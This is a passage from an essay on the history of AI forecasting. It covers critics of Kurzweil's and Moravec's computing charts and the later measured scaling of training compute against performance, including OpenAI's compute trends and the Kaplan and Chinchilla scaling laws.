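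Kurzweil replied in the New York Review of Books that the man is only the processor and that the whole system understands, just as Kurzweil understands English although none of his neurons do. Moravec made a similar argument that year. His *Letter re. "Hello, HAL"* (1999) answered the philosopher Colin McGinn, who had called the Chinese Room, Searle's original version of the thought experiment, a "devastating" argument. His *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil* (1999) estimated that the man would need about 50,000 years of rote work to produce each second of intelligent conversation. Moravec argued that the meaning would be in the huge number of notes the man made, not in his head. Searle answered that the whole system has no more access than the man does to what the symbols mean.

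The argument over consciousness has little bearing on whether machines are dangerous. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, point out that the Chinese Room puts no limit on what a machine can do. The man in Searle's chess room, for example, wins his games. Nine years before Searle's exchange with Kurzweil, Penrose wrote that on Searle's view unconscious machines could conceivably take over within Moravec's forty years. Searle did not discuss the possibility. When Kurzweil accused him of caricature, Searle listed the five claims he had found most striking in Kurzweil's book, none of which is a danger: people would move their minds onto computers, rebuild their bodies, live forever by keeping backups, accept computers as conscious, and enjoy virtual sex.

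### Software that failed to keep up

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, objected on more practical grounds. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) agreed that computers were doubling in speed every year and a half or so, but argued that programmers were not writing much better software. He even saw a "reverse Moore's Law", in which programs grew slower and more bloated until they used up whatever the new hardware provided.

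His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. Indexing took an hour in about 1990, but all night by 2000, on a far faster laptop. Part of the reason was that, for many programs, doubling the data much more than doubles the work. If the number of steps grows with the square of the data, a computer ten times as fast, given ten times as much data, has 100 times as many steps to carry out and takes ten times as long. Disk capacity had also grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks. Large programs accumulated old code that nobody dared to change, and they tended to fail completely when anything went wrong.

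Lanier saw no evidence that hardware was improving fast enough to outrun these problems. If hardware did not outrun them, he expected a "planet of helpdesks", where almost everyone worked to keep bad software running. He thought that if Kurzweil and Moravec had any credibility at all, the most important question about the future of mankind was whether software is unwieldy by nature or because people write it badly.

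Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replied with the falling price of speech recognition. He wrote that in 1985 $5,000 bought a speech recogniser that had a 1,000-word vocabulary, could not follow continuous speech and needed three hours of training. By 2001 a speech recogniser cost $50. This comparison comes close to measuring a link between computing and ability, but it has only two data points, and Lanier had already granted that speech recognition was improving. A hundredfold fall in 16 years also means that the price halved every 2.4 years, much more slowly than the yearly doubling Kurzweil claimed for hardware. The programs had improved too, but he had no scale that combined price and quality.

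Kurzweil also argued that the brain's software could not be hopelessly complicated. He estimated that the human genome contains 23 million bytes of useful information once repetition is removed, less than Microsoft Word. He also estimated that the brain's connections contain a million times more information than the genome, so the genome must specify processes by which the brain organises itself. This is a good reason to think that a short description of a learning brain exists, but it gives little indication of how long people would need to find one, because even a short description can be hard to guess.

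Kurzweil attributed the rest of the disagreement to what a colleague called "engineer's pessimism". He again used the genome project as his example. Biochemists had needed a year to transcribe one ten-thousandth of the genome, but if that amount doubles every year, the whole job takes a little over 13 years. Unlike the genome project, the job Lanier was asking about had no known size.

According to *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (Kurzweil, 2001), Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, wrote that faster chips would not necessarily get smarter. Kurzweil replied that machines were already getting smarter. In 2006 Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, criticized *The Singularity Is Near* on related grounds in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, pointing to the gap between abundant computer power and AI that works.

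In October 2011, MIT's *Technology Review* published "The Singularity Isn't Near" by Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves. They argued that programmers could not write human-level software without first understanding human cognition. They expected progress in that understanding to slow as it deepened, because each advance in neuroscience uncovers more complexity. They called this effect the complexity brake, and improvements in hardware would not remove it.

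In his reply that month, Kurzweil cited a standard planning problem that computers and programs together could solve about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000. Lanier's reverse Moore's law did not hold there. But the planning problem had an agreed definition of a correct answer, and understanding a story did not. The example also weakens the charts Kurzweil was defending, because if algorithms can contribute 43 times as much as hardware, a forecast based on hardware leaves out most of the progress.

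### Which curves can be extended

Other critics objected to the curves themselves. Besides computer prices, Kurzweil had plotted milestones in the history of life and technology, from the first cells to the personal computer, to show that they were arriving ever faster. Lanier disputed these trends in a further essay, *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000). According to the introduction on Kurzweil's own website, the issue was whether such trends can predict anything, or whether people are playing "connect-the-dots" with milestones they chose arbitrarily.

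The milestone chart plotted the time until the next milestone against the time before the present, with logarithmic scales on both axes, and the points fell near a straight line. Extending that line toward the present is a mistake because it would require infinitely many milestones before today. If each milestone followed the last after a tenth of the time remaining before the present, for example, one 1,000 years ago would be followed by others 900, 810 and 729 years ago, and so on without end. Someone who drew the same kind of chart in 1900 would have found the milestones crowding together in 1900. The pattern can arise because people remember recent events in more detail.

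Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made this argument in the essay "The Singularity Is Always Near", citing the blogger Kevin Drum's extended version of the chart. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil agreed that such a line should not be extended and called Drum's version "utterly invalid". He said a straight line should be extended only if it shows exponential growth against calendar time and technologies exist that can sustain that growth. His price-performance chart uses calendar time, so this criticism does not refute it.

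Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had compiled some of the milestone data that Kurzweil used, attacked the exponential itself in "The Singularity Myth" (2006). Modis argued that natural growth follows an S-curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. The standard formula is

**size = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t₀*)))**

where *k* sets the speed of growth and *t₀* is the date when growth is halfway to the ceiling. Early on, this is almost the same as an exponential with the same *k*. A quantity that has reached 1% of its ceiling lies exactly 1% below that exponential, and one that has reached 10% lies 10% below it. On an axis where each division is a factor of a thousand, neither difference is visible. A forecaster who needs another millionfold increase therefore can't tell from the plotted points whether growth will stop after a factor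 of 100.

Kurzweil's defence was that computing had already passed through several such S-curves, with a new technology taking over each time, which is a fair description of the past hundred years. Armstrong and colleagues later drew much the same distinction between his computing data and his broader theory. They judged his Law of Accelerating Returns "almost certainly in error" as a theory of life and technology in general, because a meteor or a worse Black Death could have shifted the dates of evolution and industry by a long way. But they could think of few ways in which a technological civilisation would have survived the past fifty years without exponential progress in computing. The curve-fitting critics therefore did the most damage to the broader theory, which the forecast of brain-level hardware did not need.

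### Bill Joy's alarm

The charts frightened Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had designed some of the hardware and software behind the growth they showed. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, April 2000), he described meeting Kurzweil at a conference in 1998, reading part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before publication, and then turning to Moravec's *Robot*. He had assumed that Moore's law would run out in about 2010, but recent progress in molecular electronics persuaded him that it could continue for another thirty years, and that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought this would be enough for the robots that Kurzweil and Moravec described.

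In his manifesto, Lanier summarises the two dangers that Joy saw in such machines. The machines might learn to reproduce and improve themselves, then push humanity aside as casually as people clear a forest for a housing development. They might also remain under human control and allow one madman to design an epidemic. Joy feared genetic engineering and nanotechnology as much as robots, because all three could produce things that copy themselves.

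Joy took the claim that ability follows computer power from Kurzweil and Moravec and added no evidence for it, so anyone who had rejected it in their books had no new reason to accept it in his essay. His essay differed from their books in tone. Much of the debate that followed was about his proposal to give up some kinds of research. Dertouzos and Kurzweil both rejected the proposal, although Kurzweil wrote that he shared Joy's concerns about self-replicating technologies. Lanier responded with a different fear, that an industry and a society would be trapped in bad software. The essay made the dangers of future technology a subject of public argument but led to little research on controlling advanced AI.

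### The founders of AI-risk research

A handful of people did change their careers, and some of them had used the charts. Yudkowsky's 1996 essay based its date for the singularity on hardware trends, though he has said he came to the idea itself through Vinge. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI. Within a few years he had concluded that such a machine would be dangerous unless its designers gave it the right goals, and the institute turned to that problem. The hardware trend had made the subject seem urgent to him while he still favoured going faster. He changed his mind because of an argument about goals, which charts of computer power do not measure.

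Bostrom's 1998 paper used Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, and the charts influenced how soon he thought superintelligence might come. There is much less reason to credit them for the creation of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where he became founding director in 2005. The institute also studied human enhancement and other threats to human survival, and the case for studying those threats does not depend on when computers match the brain.

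Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, is the clearest case of someone who believed the charts. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Legg said that he had formed his expectations in about 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book convinced him that computing power and the world's supply of data would both grow exponentially for decades. He concluded that algorithms that could use more of both would become increasingly valuable. By 2011 he expected roughly human-level AI in about 2028.

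Legg improves on the charts by explaining why more computing should produce more ability and which kind of program would benefit. He gave this account more than twenty years after reading the book, so he may remember his reasoning as neater than it was. But his concern about danger was recorded at the time, in a 2011 interview for LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky had started. Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind.

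The charts also helped bring these people together. Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel helped set up the Singularity Summit, a conference that the Singularity Institute ran from 2006. The founders of DeepMind met Thiel through the 2010 summit, and he became one of their first investors. Kurzweil's audience thus supplied some of the early money and contacts for people who were much more worried about AI than he was.

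### What AI researchers concluded in 2009

Most AI researchers had other views. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. The panel met at Asilomar in California in February 2009 and published an interim report that August. One group within the panel considered public fears about AI that science fiction had popularized.

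The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity", and humans losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. It still supported more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computer systems, to reduce the chance of unexpected outcomes.

The assessment is some evidence of uptake, since a scientific society commissioned it. But the panel treated the singularity mainly as a popular belief to be examined. It did not publish its own forecast to replace Kurzweil's or say what evidence would change its mind. Within two years of the report, Legg and his colleagues had founded a company to build general AI, and Legg was calling AI the greatest risk of the century.

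### Aaronson on why he disbelieved Kurzweil

Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who reviewed *The Singularity Is Near* in 2008, explained in a 2022 talk, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, why he had not believed Kurzweil's graphs. He remembered them as a claim that human-level intelligence would simply emerge if people sprinkled enough computing power around like pixie dust, which sounded to him like "the stupidest thesis I've ever heard". When he studied computer science in the 1990s, neural networks were already well known, and were known to work only somewhat. He thought that multiplying something that doesn't work by a million usually gives you something that still doesn't work. By the time of the lecture he was working on AI safety at OpenAI, and he told his audience that Kurzweil had been far more right than most people expected.

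Aaronson's recollection is unfair to Kurzweil in one respect, because it omits Kurzweil's plan to get the software by copying the brain. Searle also gave that plan little attention in his 1999 review, which was one of Kurzweil's complaints about it. But the systems that changed Aaronson's mind were neural networks of a kind familiar for decades, with some new ideas and vastly more computing power and data, and they did not come from brain scans. Aaronson's caricature of Kurzweil's argument therefore turned out to be a better forecast than Kurzweil's own plan.

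A year later, in *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson gave another reason for dismissing Kurzweil. Predictions such as a singularity in about 2045 seemed to him "so absurdly precise" that no sound method could have produced them. This inference was understandable but mistaken, because the dates came from arithmetic that gives an exact year for any inputs. A reader who understood the calculation could have replaced the year with a range of several decades and kept the argument.

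Aaronson also looked for the flaw in his own reasoning. In a 2009 podcast with Yudkowsky, he had said that, for all he knew, human-level AI might be thousands of years away. He had thought of this as extreme uncertainty. He later saw that he had demanded proof only from people who predicted dramatic change, and had in practice assumed that things would stay much the same. He still knew of no principle that would have let him predict what happened.

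Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, described a similar conflict in a comment under the post. Some of Kurzweil's predictions seemed to him to rest on little more than the belief that one more thing would follow an exponential curve. But he wrote that many earlier predictions had come true, that Kurzweil's record was better than his own, and that he had been leaning more and more towards Kurzweil's side. Armstrong and colleagues had tested that record with nine volunteers, who judged Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 to be true or weakly true in 42% of their assessments. The researchers considered this impressive for such specific claims, but were less impressed by the score of 102 right out of 108 that Kurzweil gave himself.

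### Weighing the explanations

Five explanations could account for the small effect of the charts. Some of them appear in what critics wrote at the time, while others come mainly from people looking back:

| Explanation | At the time | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No measured link from computer power to ability | Dertouzos and Lanier doubted that speed brings intelligence | Aaronson |
| The poor AI of the day | Lanier | Aaronson |
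| The company the charts kept | Penrose and Searle, at length | Aaronson, on exact dates |
| Presentation as promise more than danger | Penrose disliked Moravec's calm | Mostly an inference from the texts |
| The distance of the threat | Aaronson's "thousands of years" in 2009 | Mostly an inference from the texts |

The lack of a demonstrated link between computer power and ability explains why people rejected the forecast. Showing that link would have been the right response to Dertouzos, Lanier and the young Aaronson. But the critics of the time complained about its absence in general terms, and Penrose and Searle did not ask for a plot of test scores against computing power. The one good plot, for chess, made no difference to Searle, who thought Deep Blue no more relevant to human psychology than a pocket calculator. A measured link would not have settled whether AI was dangerous, either.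 Moravec and Kurzweil were as sure as anyone that ability would follow computer power, and they looked forward to it. Hanson, in the commentary on Moravec's 1998 paper, wrote that the paper had made him consider becoming "much more hopeful about AI timescales".

It is also hard to separate the missing link from the poor quality of AI. Lanier wrote that people had given no evidence that they could write software smart enough to design its own successors, and that the field kept selling the same failures under new names, such as "expert systems" and "intelligent agents". The magazine Lingua Franca, in an article on Moravec, reported that AI programs had no common sense and that the best medical one would prescribe penicillin for a broken bicycle. Moravec replied, and repeated in *Robots, After All* (2003), that AI programs had been running on machines of about the same power for decades. Kurzweil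 replied in *One Half an Argument* that people stop calling something AI as soon as it works. To accept either reply, readers had to discount what they saw on their own computers. Aaronson changed his mind when he saw what the new systems could do, not because of a chart, which suggests that a well-measured trend in bad AI would have persuaded few people in 2000.

The reviews best support the explanation that critics rejected the charts because of the speculation published with them. Penrose's main complaint about *Mind Children* was that it failed to separate established fact from "wild speculation". Moravec had proposed that future computers could work out every detail of the past by running the equations of physics backwards, and could then bring the dead back to life. Penrose, who knew the physics, called this a total misconception. Searle thought that Kurzweil's book began to "go over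 the edge" when it described people leaving their bodies. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, reviewing it in *Science*, wrote that Kurzweil's blunders in history and philosophy inspired "little confidence in his imaginings about the future" (quoted in the Nature Institute's *Where Shall the Mind Look for Itself?*).

This was a reasonable way to read the books. Few readers could check an estimate of the brain's computing power, so they judged the authors by the claims they could check. Reading them this way also drew attention away from the computing charts, which were among the more careful parts of either book. McCarthy had warned Moravec about wishful thinking before *Mind Children* was published.

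The charts' cheerful presentation also mattered, though less than it might seem. Searle read Kurzweil as saying that people and machines could not come into conflict, because people would soon be machines. Leithauser's *New Yorker* piece *No Loyalty to DNA* (1989) introduced Moravec's robots as a new branch on the tree of life, at a time when many books described the loss of species. Readers of these pieces had little reason to think of AI as a hazard. But Vinge had written about extinction in 1993, and Joy told a large audience in 2000 that the same curves led to disaster. If tone had been the main obstacle, Joy's essay should have produced far more research than it did.

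Distance in time is the weakest of the five as an independent cause. Kurzweil and Moravec forecast human-level machines within twenty to forty years, well within most readers' lifetimes, so only people who had already rejected the forecasts could regard the threat as remote. Aaronson's estimate of thousands of years came from his doubts about the charts, so it can't also explain those doubts.

A sixth explanation, from Aaronson's lecture, is that even people who accepted the danger might not have known what to do about it. In 2000 the most concrete proposal was Joy's, which was to stop the research. Aaronson had known about Yudkowsky's warnings since about 2006 but kept his distance from them. Even if he had agreed that a superintelligent machine might one day decide to kill everyone, he would have asked, "What do you want me to do about it?" He believed that a science needs either experiments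 or a rigorous mathematical theory to show researchers when they are wrong. He thought the study of AI risk had neither, and feared that people would therefore work on whatever the field's leaders called important. In his view, this changed only when systems such as GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, gave researchers something to test.

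## How computation was linked to measured performance, 2012 to 2022

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their program, AlexNet, was a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters over an image and learns from labelled examples what each filter should detect. Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018) calls it the breakthrough convolutional network. Researchers had built similar networks in the 1990s but trained them with far less computation.

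The earlier charts extrapolated hardware trends by plotting the power of computers on sale. Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a particular system, so researchers who can estimate it can compare it with that system's results.

### Counting operations

In May 2018 OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the training compute of 15 well-known systems. Where a paper described the network fully, OpenAI counted the operations:

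**training compute = operations per example × 3 × number of examples × passes through the data**

Running AlexNet forwards on one image took 1.5 billion operations, and working backwards to adjust its parameters, the numbers that training sets, took about twice as many. Training did this 90 times for each of 1.2 million images, which comes to about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

When a paper left out the details, OpenAI multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their peak. AlexNet took five or six days on two graphics cards, each with a peak of 1.58 trillion operations a second. The method again gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, whereas estimates of the brain's computing power had differed by factors of a thousand or more.

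The AlexNet figure can also be used to test McCarthy's 1976 argument that an old computer could run a known brute-force method slowly. If one instruction counts as one operation, training AlexNet would have taken about 16,000 years at 1 MIPS, Moravec's figure for typical AI programs until 1990, and 32 years at 500 MIPS, his figure for 1998. People with the right method therefore could not have shown that it worked, which supports Moravec over McCarthy. But they would also have needed more than a million labelled photographs, so computing power was not the only obstacle.

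### A doubling every 3.4 months

Training compute rose more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017. OpenAI fitted a trend line that doubles every 3.4 months. If compute had doubled every two years, it would have grown only sevenfold in that time. OpenAI originally used an 18-month doubling time for Moore's law, which gave twelvefold growth. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves that earlier wording.

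By either comparison, ordinary improvements in chips explain little of the rise. OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them, and some of it to chips designed for neural networks. Moravec's and Kurzweil's charts could not have shown this growth because they held spending fixed at $1,000.

OpenAI's chart still showed only an input. It plotted training compute against the date, without scores for what the systems could do. The chart covered systems that used a lot of computation for their time, but OpenAI also listed some important results that had used very little. These included the transformer, the network design behind later language models. The transformer described in the original 2017 paper used about 20,000 times less training compute than AlphaGo Zero.

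Unlike Moravec and Kurzweil, OpenAI drew a warning from its chart. It argued that even a reasonable possibility of rapid gains in ability made it critical to start addressing safety and malicious use at once.

OpenAI later added systems going back to 1959. Up to 2012, their training compute doubled about every two years, and periods of low funding for AI had little effect on it. This seems to conflict with Moravec's account of a "big freeze", in which AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS for three decades, although OpenAI cited that account in a footnote. Both could be right, because Moravec described the typical laboratory's machine, while OpenAI counted the total computation used to train each of a few prominent learning systems. OpenAI's older figures are accurate only to within about a factor of ten.

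### The slowdown after 2018

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth in AI compute "astoundingly fast" and examined what would happen if it continued. OpenAI's own figures show why it would be hard to sustain. OpenAI thought the largest training runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, and it put the world's yearly spending on hardware at $1 trillion. If hardware for one run cost $5 million in 2018 and its price-performance doubled every two years, doubling compute every 3.4 months would have raised that cost to $1 trillion in about six years.

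The trend ended well before that. In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, the largest neural network anyone had trained. Gwern pointed out in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that it used only about twice the training compute of AlphaGo Zero. At the 2018 rate, training compute would have grown several hundredfold in the two and a half years between the two systems.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Fivefold growth is a doubling every 5.2 months. The largest known run it lists is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a billion times AlexNet's total. If the 3.4-month doubling had continued from AlphaGo Zero until Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run would have been some 50,000 times bigger than Grok 4's. OpenAI had warned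 that past trends could not show how long that pace would last.

According to Epoch AI, the cost of a leading training run rises about 3.5-fold a year, and the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together, these rates imply that training compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, which is close to the measured rate. About a quarter of the doublings in training compute come from better performance per dollar, the only part a chart like Moravec's would track. The rest come from higher spending, which can slow for other reasons. Epoch AI also found that training runs had been getting 1.4 times longer each year and would reach nine months in about 2027. It expects runs longer than that to be uneconomic, so growth in compute may slow unless developers add chips faster.

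### Error falls along a predictable curve

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu made the first broad measurements of how scale affects performance. Their 2017 paper, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, covered translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They took portions of each set of training data, starting with about 0.1% and roughly doubling the size each time, so that the largest was a hundred to a thousand times the smallest. For each portion, they searched for the model size that gave the fewest errors on separate test data. The work took about 50 years of computing time on graphics chips.

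In every field the error followed a power law:

**error = *a* × *m*^(−*b*)**

Here *m* is the amount of training data and *a* and *b* are constants. On a chart with two logarithmic axes this is a straight line, and *b* is its steepness.

| Task | *b* | Error left after ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.128 | 74% |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 86% |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 81% |
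| Naming the object in an image | 0.309 | 49% |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% |

The last column is calculated from the exponents. Theory had mostly predicted a *b* of 0.5 or 1, so the researchers had to measure the exponents. Better network designs lowered the line without making it steeper.

The power law also had a lower limit. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the image classifiers did no better than random guessing, and adding a few more images hardly helped. Anyone who tested a network only in that range would have concluded, as the young Aaronson did, that scaling it up was pointless.

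### Kaplan's formulas and a worked example

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, studied language modeling in more detail in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Their models were transformers that predict the next token, a word or part of a word. The researchers varied the number of parameters from 768 to 1.5 billion and the training data from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They also varied the shape of the network, but at a fixed number of parameters, changing the ratio of width to depth fortyfold had only a slight effect on performance.

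They measured loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a 10% chance would have a loss of 2.3, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. When only one factor limited the model, the loss *L* followed these formulas:

**L = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ parameters)^0.076**

**L = (5.4 × 10¹³ ÷ tokens of data)^0.095**

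**L = (3.1 × 10⁸ ÷ training compute)^0.050**

In the last formula, training compute is in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The formula held over a hundred-millionfold range of training compute.

Suppose a developer spends 1 petaflop/s-day. The loss is then (3.1 × 10⁸)^0.050, or 2.66. Ten times as much computation multiplies it by 10^(−0.050), which is 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. Each further factor of ten does the same:

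| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15% |

These gains are small, since halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much computation. But they are regular, like the roughly constant number of rating points that chess programs gained from each doubling of speed.

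Kaplan and colleagues also estimated where their formulas had to fail. By their calculations, the most efficient way to use more computation was to increase the model's size quickly and the amount of data slowly. Eventually the loss predicted from training computation would fall below the lowest loss possible with that much data. They expected the formulas to break down at or before about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten.

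GPT-3 provided a test of the prediction within months. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest model in the study. According to Gwern, its loss continued along the predicted curve. Gwern was surprised, having expected the returns to start shrinking by that size.

### Chinchilla corrects the recipe

The advice to favour larger models was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with

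**L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28**

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, since nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the penalty for a finite model and the third the penalty for finite training. Training compute is about 6*ND* operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade one penalty against the other.

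Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using a tenfold increase in training compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and the training data 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should become about 3.2 times larger. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments made during training and which developers lower on a schedule as a run proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run. The losses they measured partway through a long schedule were higher than those a shorter run would have reached with a schedule matched to its length, so they underestimated how well models trained on less data could perform.

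DeepMind had earlier trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate the best model size for the same amount of computation. The results ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters, which made Gopher four to seven times too large. The researchers therefore trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same number of operations. The formula gives losses of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Professional-standard forecasters had expected the best score by June 2023 to be only 63.4%. Chinchilla also used a better training algorithm, so the comparison was not perfectly controlled, and it was the only test at that scale.

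Under this formula, ten times Chinchilla's training compute, split equally between model size and training data, would lower the loss from 1.94 to about 1.86, a drop of 4% instead of the 11% in the worked example. No model can remove 1.69 of that loss, but the part above 1.69 would still fall by 29%.

### How well the formulas hold now

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from DeepMind's plots and could not reproduce the published fit. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had biased the printed constants. The stated uncertainty was so small that it would have required over 600,000 experiments, but DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500. The researchers' corrected fit agreed with two other methods that Hoffmann and colleagues had used, which supported the main finding.

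Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the published sizes of the Chinchilla models differed by up to 15.2% from those calculated from the models' designs. The best ratio of training data to model size stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter whichever sizes they used. Adding the same number of parameters to every model, or exaggerating the differences between large and small models, could change that ratio.

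The exact shape of the curve is less certain. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a revised one. On one large set of training runs, the Chinchilla formula accounts for 99.5% of the variation in loss, but its errors when extended to larger models are about three times those of the revised formula. A near-perfect fit to past data therefore leaves doubt about the next model, as it did for anyone choosing a slope for Moravec's chart. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports power laws even for small transformers trained on random paths through a random network, data that contain no power law. It also notes that the Chinchilla formula lacks theoretical support. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating any scaling law as a description of only the range that researchers have tested.

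Developers now deliberately depart from the 20-to-1 ratio of training tokens to parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained on far more data takes less compute to run. The compute needed to run a model, which is the quantity Moravec compared with the brain, is therefore affecting how developers design systems again.

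### What the old charts could not test

Researchers who fit scaling laws choose the model size and the data, hold the method fixed, and measure the result. Early forecasters had no comparable experiments outside games such as chess.

The older charts' formula related computing speed to date. Combining such a trend with a scaling law, which relates computation to error, gives an estimate of how error changes over time. If training compute grew fivefold a year and Kaplan's exponent still applied at current scale, loss would fall by about 8% a year. Kurzweil could have given an annual rate of change for the price of computing, but not for how well any program would perform.

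Errors in scaling-law predictions also show up quickly. OpenAI tested Kaplan's curve with GPT-3 within months, and DeepMind corrected his method for dividing computing power between model size and training data in about two years. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was still in dispute decades later because nobody could test it by experiment.

### From lower loss to ability and danger

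A formula for loss cannot be used to determine what a model will be able to do at a given loss. Kaplan and colleagues compared this to economic growth, which can be smooth without revealing which technologies produce it. GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Gwern knew of nobody who had made a quantitative prediction that this ability would appear at that scale, or who could say what abilities the next model would gain.

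A model's loss can be only loosely connected to its test scores. Chinchilla's predicted loss was only 3% lower than Gopher's, but it scored more than seven points higher on MMLU overall. On the college mathematics section, it scored lower than Gopher, at 32% compared with 37%. Later researchers responded to this problem by measuring ability directly, for example with time horizons.

The formulas have even less to do with danger. Hoffmann and colleagues used an automatic classifier to score 25,000 passages that Chinchilla generated without a prompt for toxicity, such as insults and threats. The average score was 0.087, a negligible difference from Gopher's 0.081, and they concluded that toxicity was largely independent of loss. Loss also doesn't measure the risk of a machine escaping human control, which is a much more serious hazard than toxic text.

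### Were the early forecasters right about the cause?

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement-learning researcher Sutton (2019) argued that the most effective methods in 70 years of AI research were general ones that use computation, because the cost of computation had fallen exponentially. He wrote that most researchers had worked as if their computers would stay the same, so they improved programs by adding human knowledge. This helps within the span of a typical project, but over a slightly longer period much more computation becomes available and the general methods do better. Sutton gave Deep Blue's victory as an example, and recalled that researchers who had tried to build an understanding of chess into their programs took the defeat badly.

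Sutton's argument is close to what Moravec told McCarthy in 1976. Chess is a less clear example than Sutton suggests, because Deep Blue's team put chess knowledge ahead of speed for the rematch. But language models fit Sutton's description well, since they learn grammar and facts from text that nobody has annotated with rules.

Gwern went further and credited Moravec with getting the dates right. Gwern wrote that Moravec's curves implied affordable insect-level systems in the 2010s and the first systems somewhat below human level in the 2020s, and that as of 2020 "these forecasts are holding up". In a comment quoted under *Are we in an AI overhang*, Gwern wrote that progress in deep learning had been easy to predict for anyone who accepted the views of Moravec and a few others.

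Gwern also explained how predicting text could lead to intelligence. A model first learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words go together. These steps greatly lower its error, but later improvements are tiny. For example, always choosing correctly between "he" and "she" lowers the error by less than 0.02 bits per character. People score about 0.7 on this scale, and a model near the end of this process scores between 1 and 2. To remove the last errors, a model has to keep track of who is alive, what happens to ice cream in a freezer, and what the characters in a story want. If this is right, small drops in error late in training could bring large gains in ability. Gwern had never found the argument convincing in advance, because a model might have needed more text than exists, or stopped improving after learning surface patterns.

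A LessWrong post, *larger language models may disappoint you*, replied by setting out the enthusiasts' argument step by step. The argument begins with the claim that more computation and data will keep lowering the loss. Scaling laws are good evidence for that claim, at least within the range researchers have tested, but much weaker evidence that a low enough loss amounts to general intelligence.

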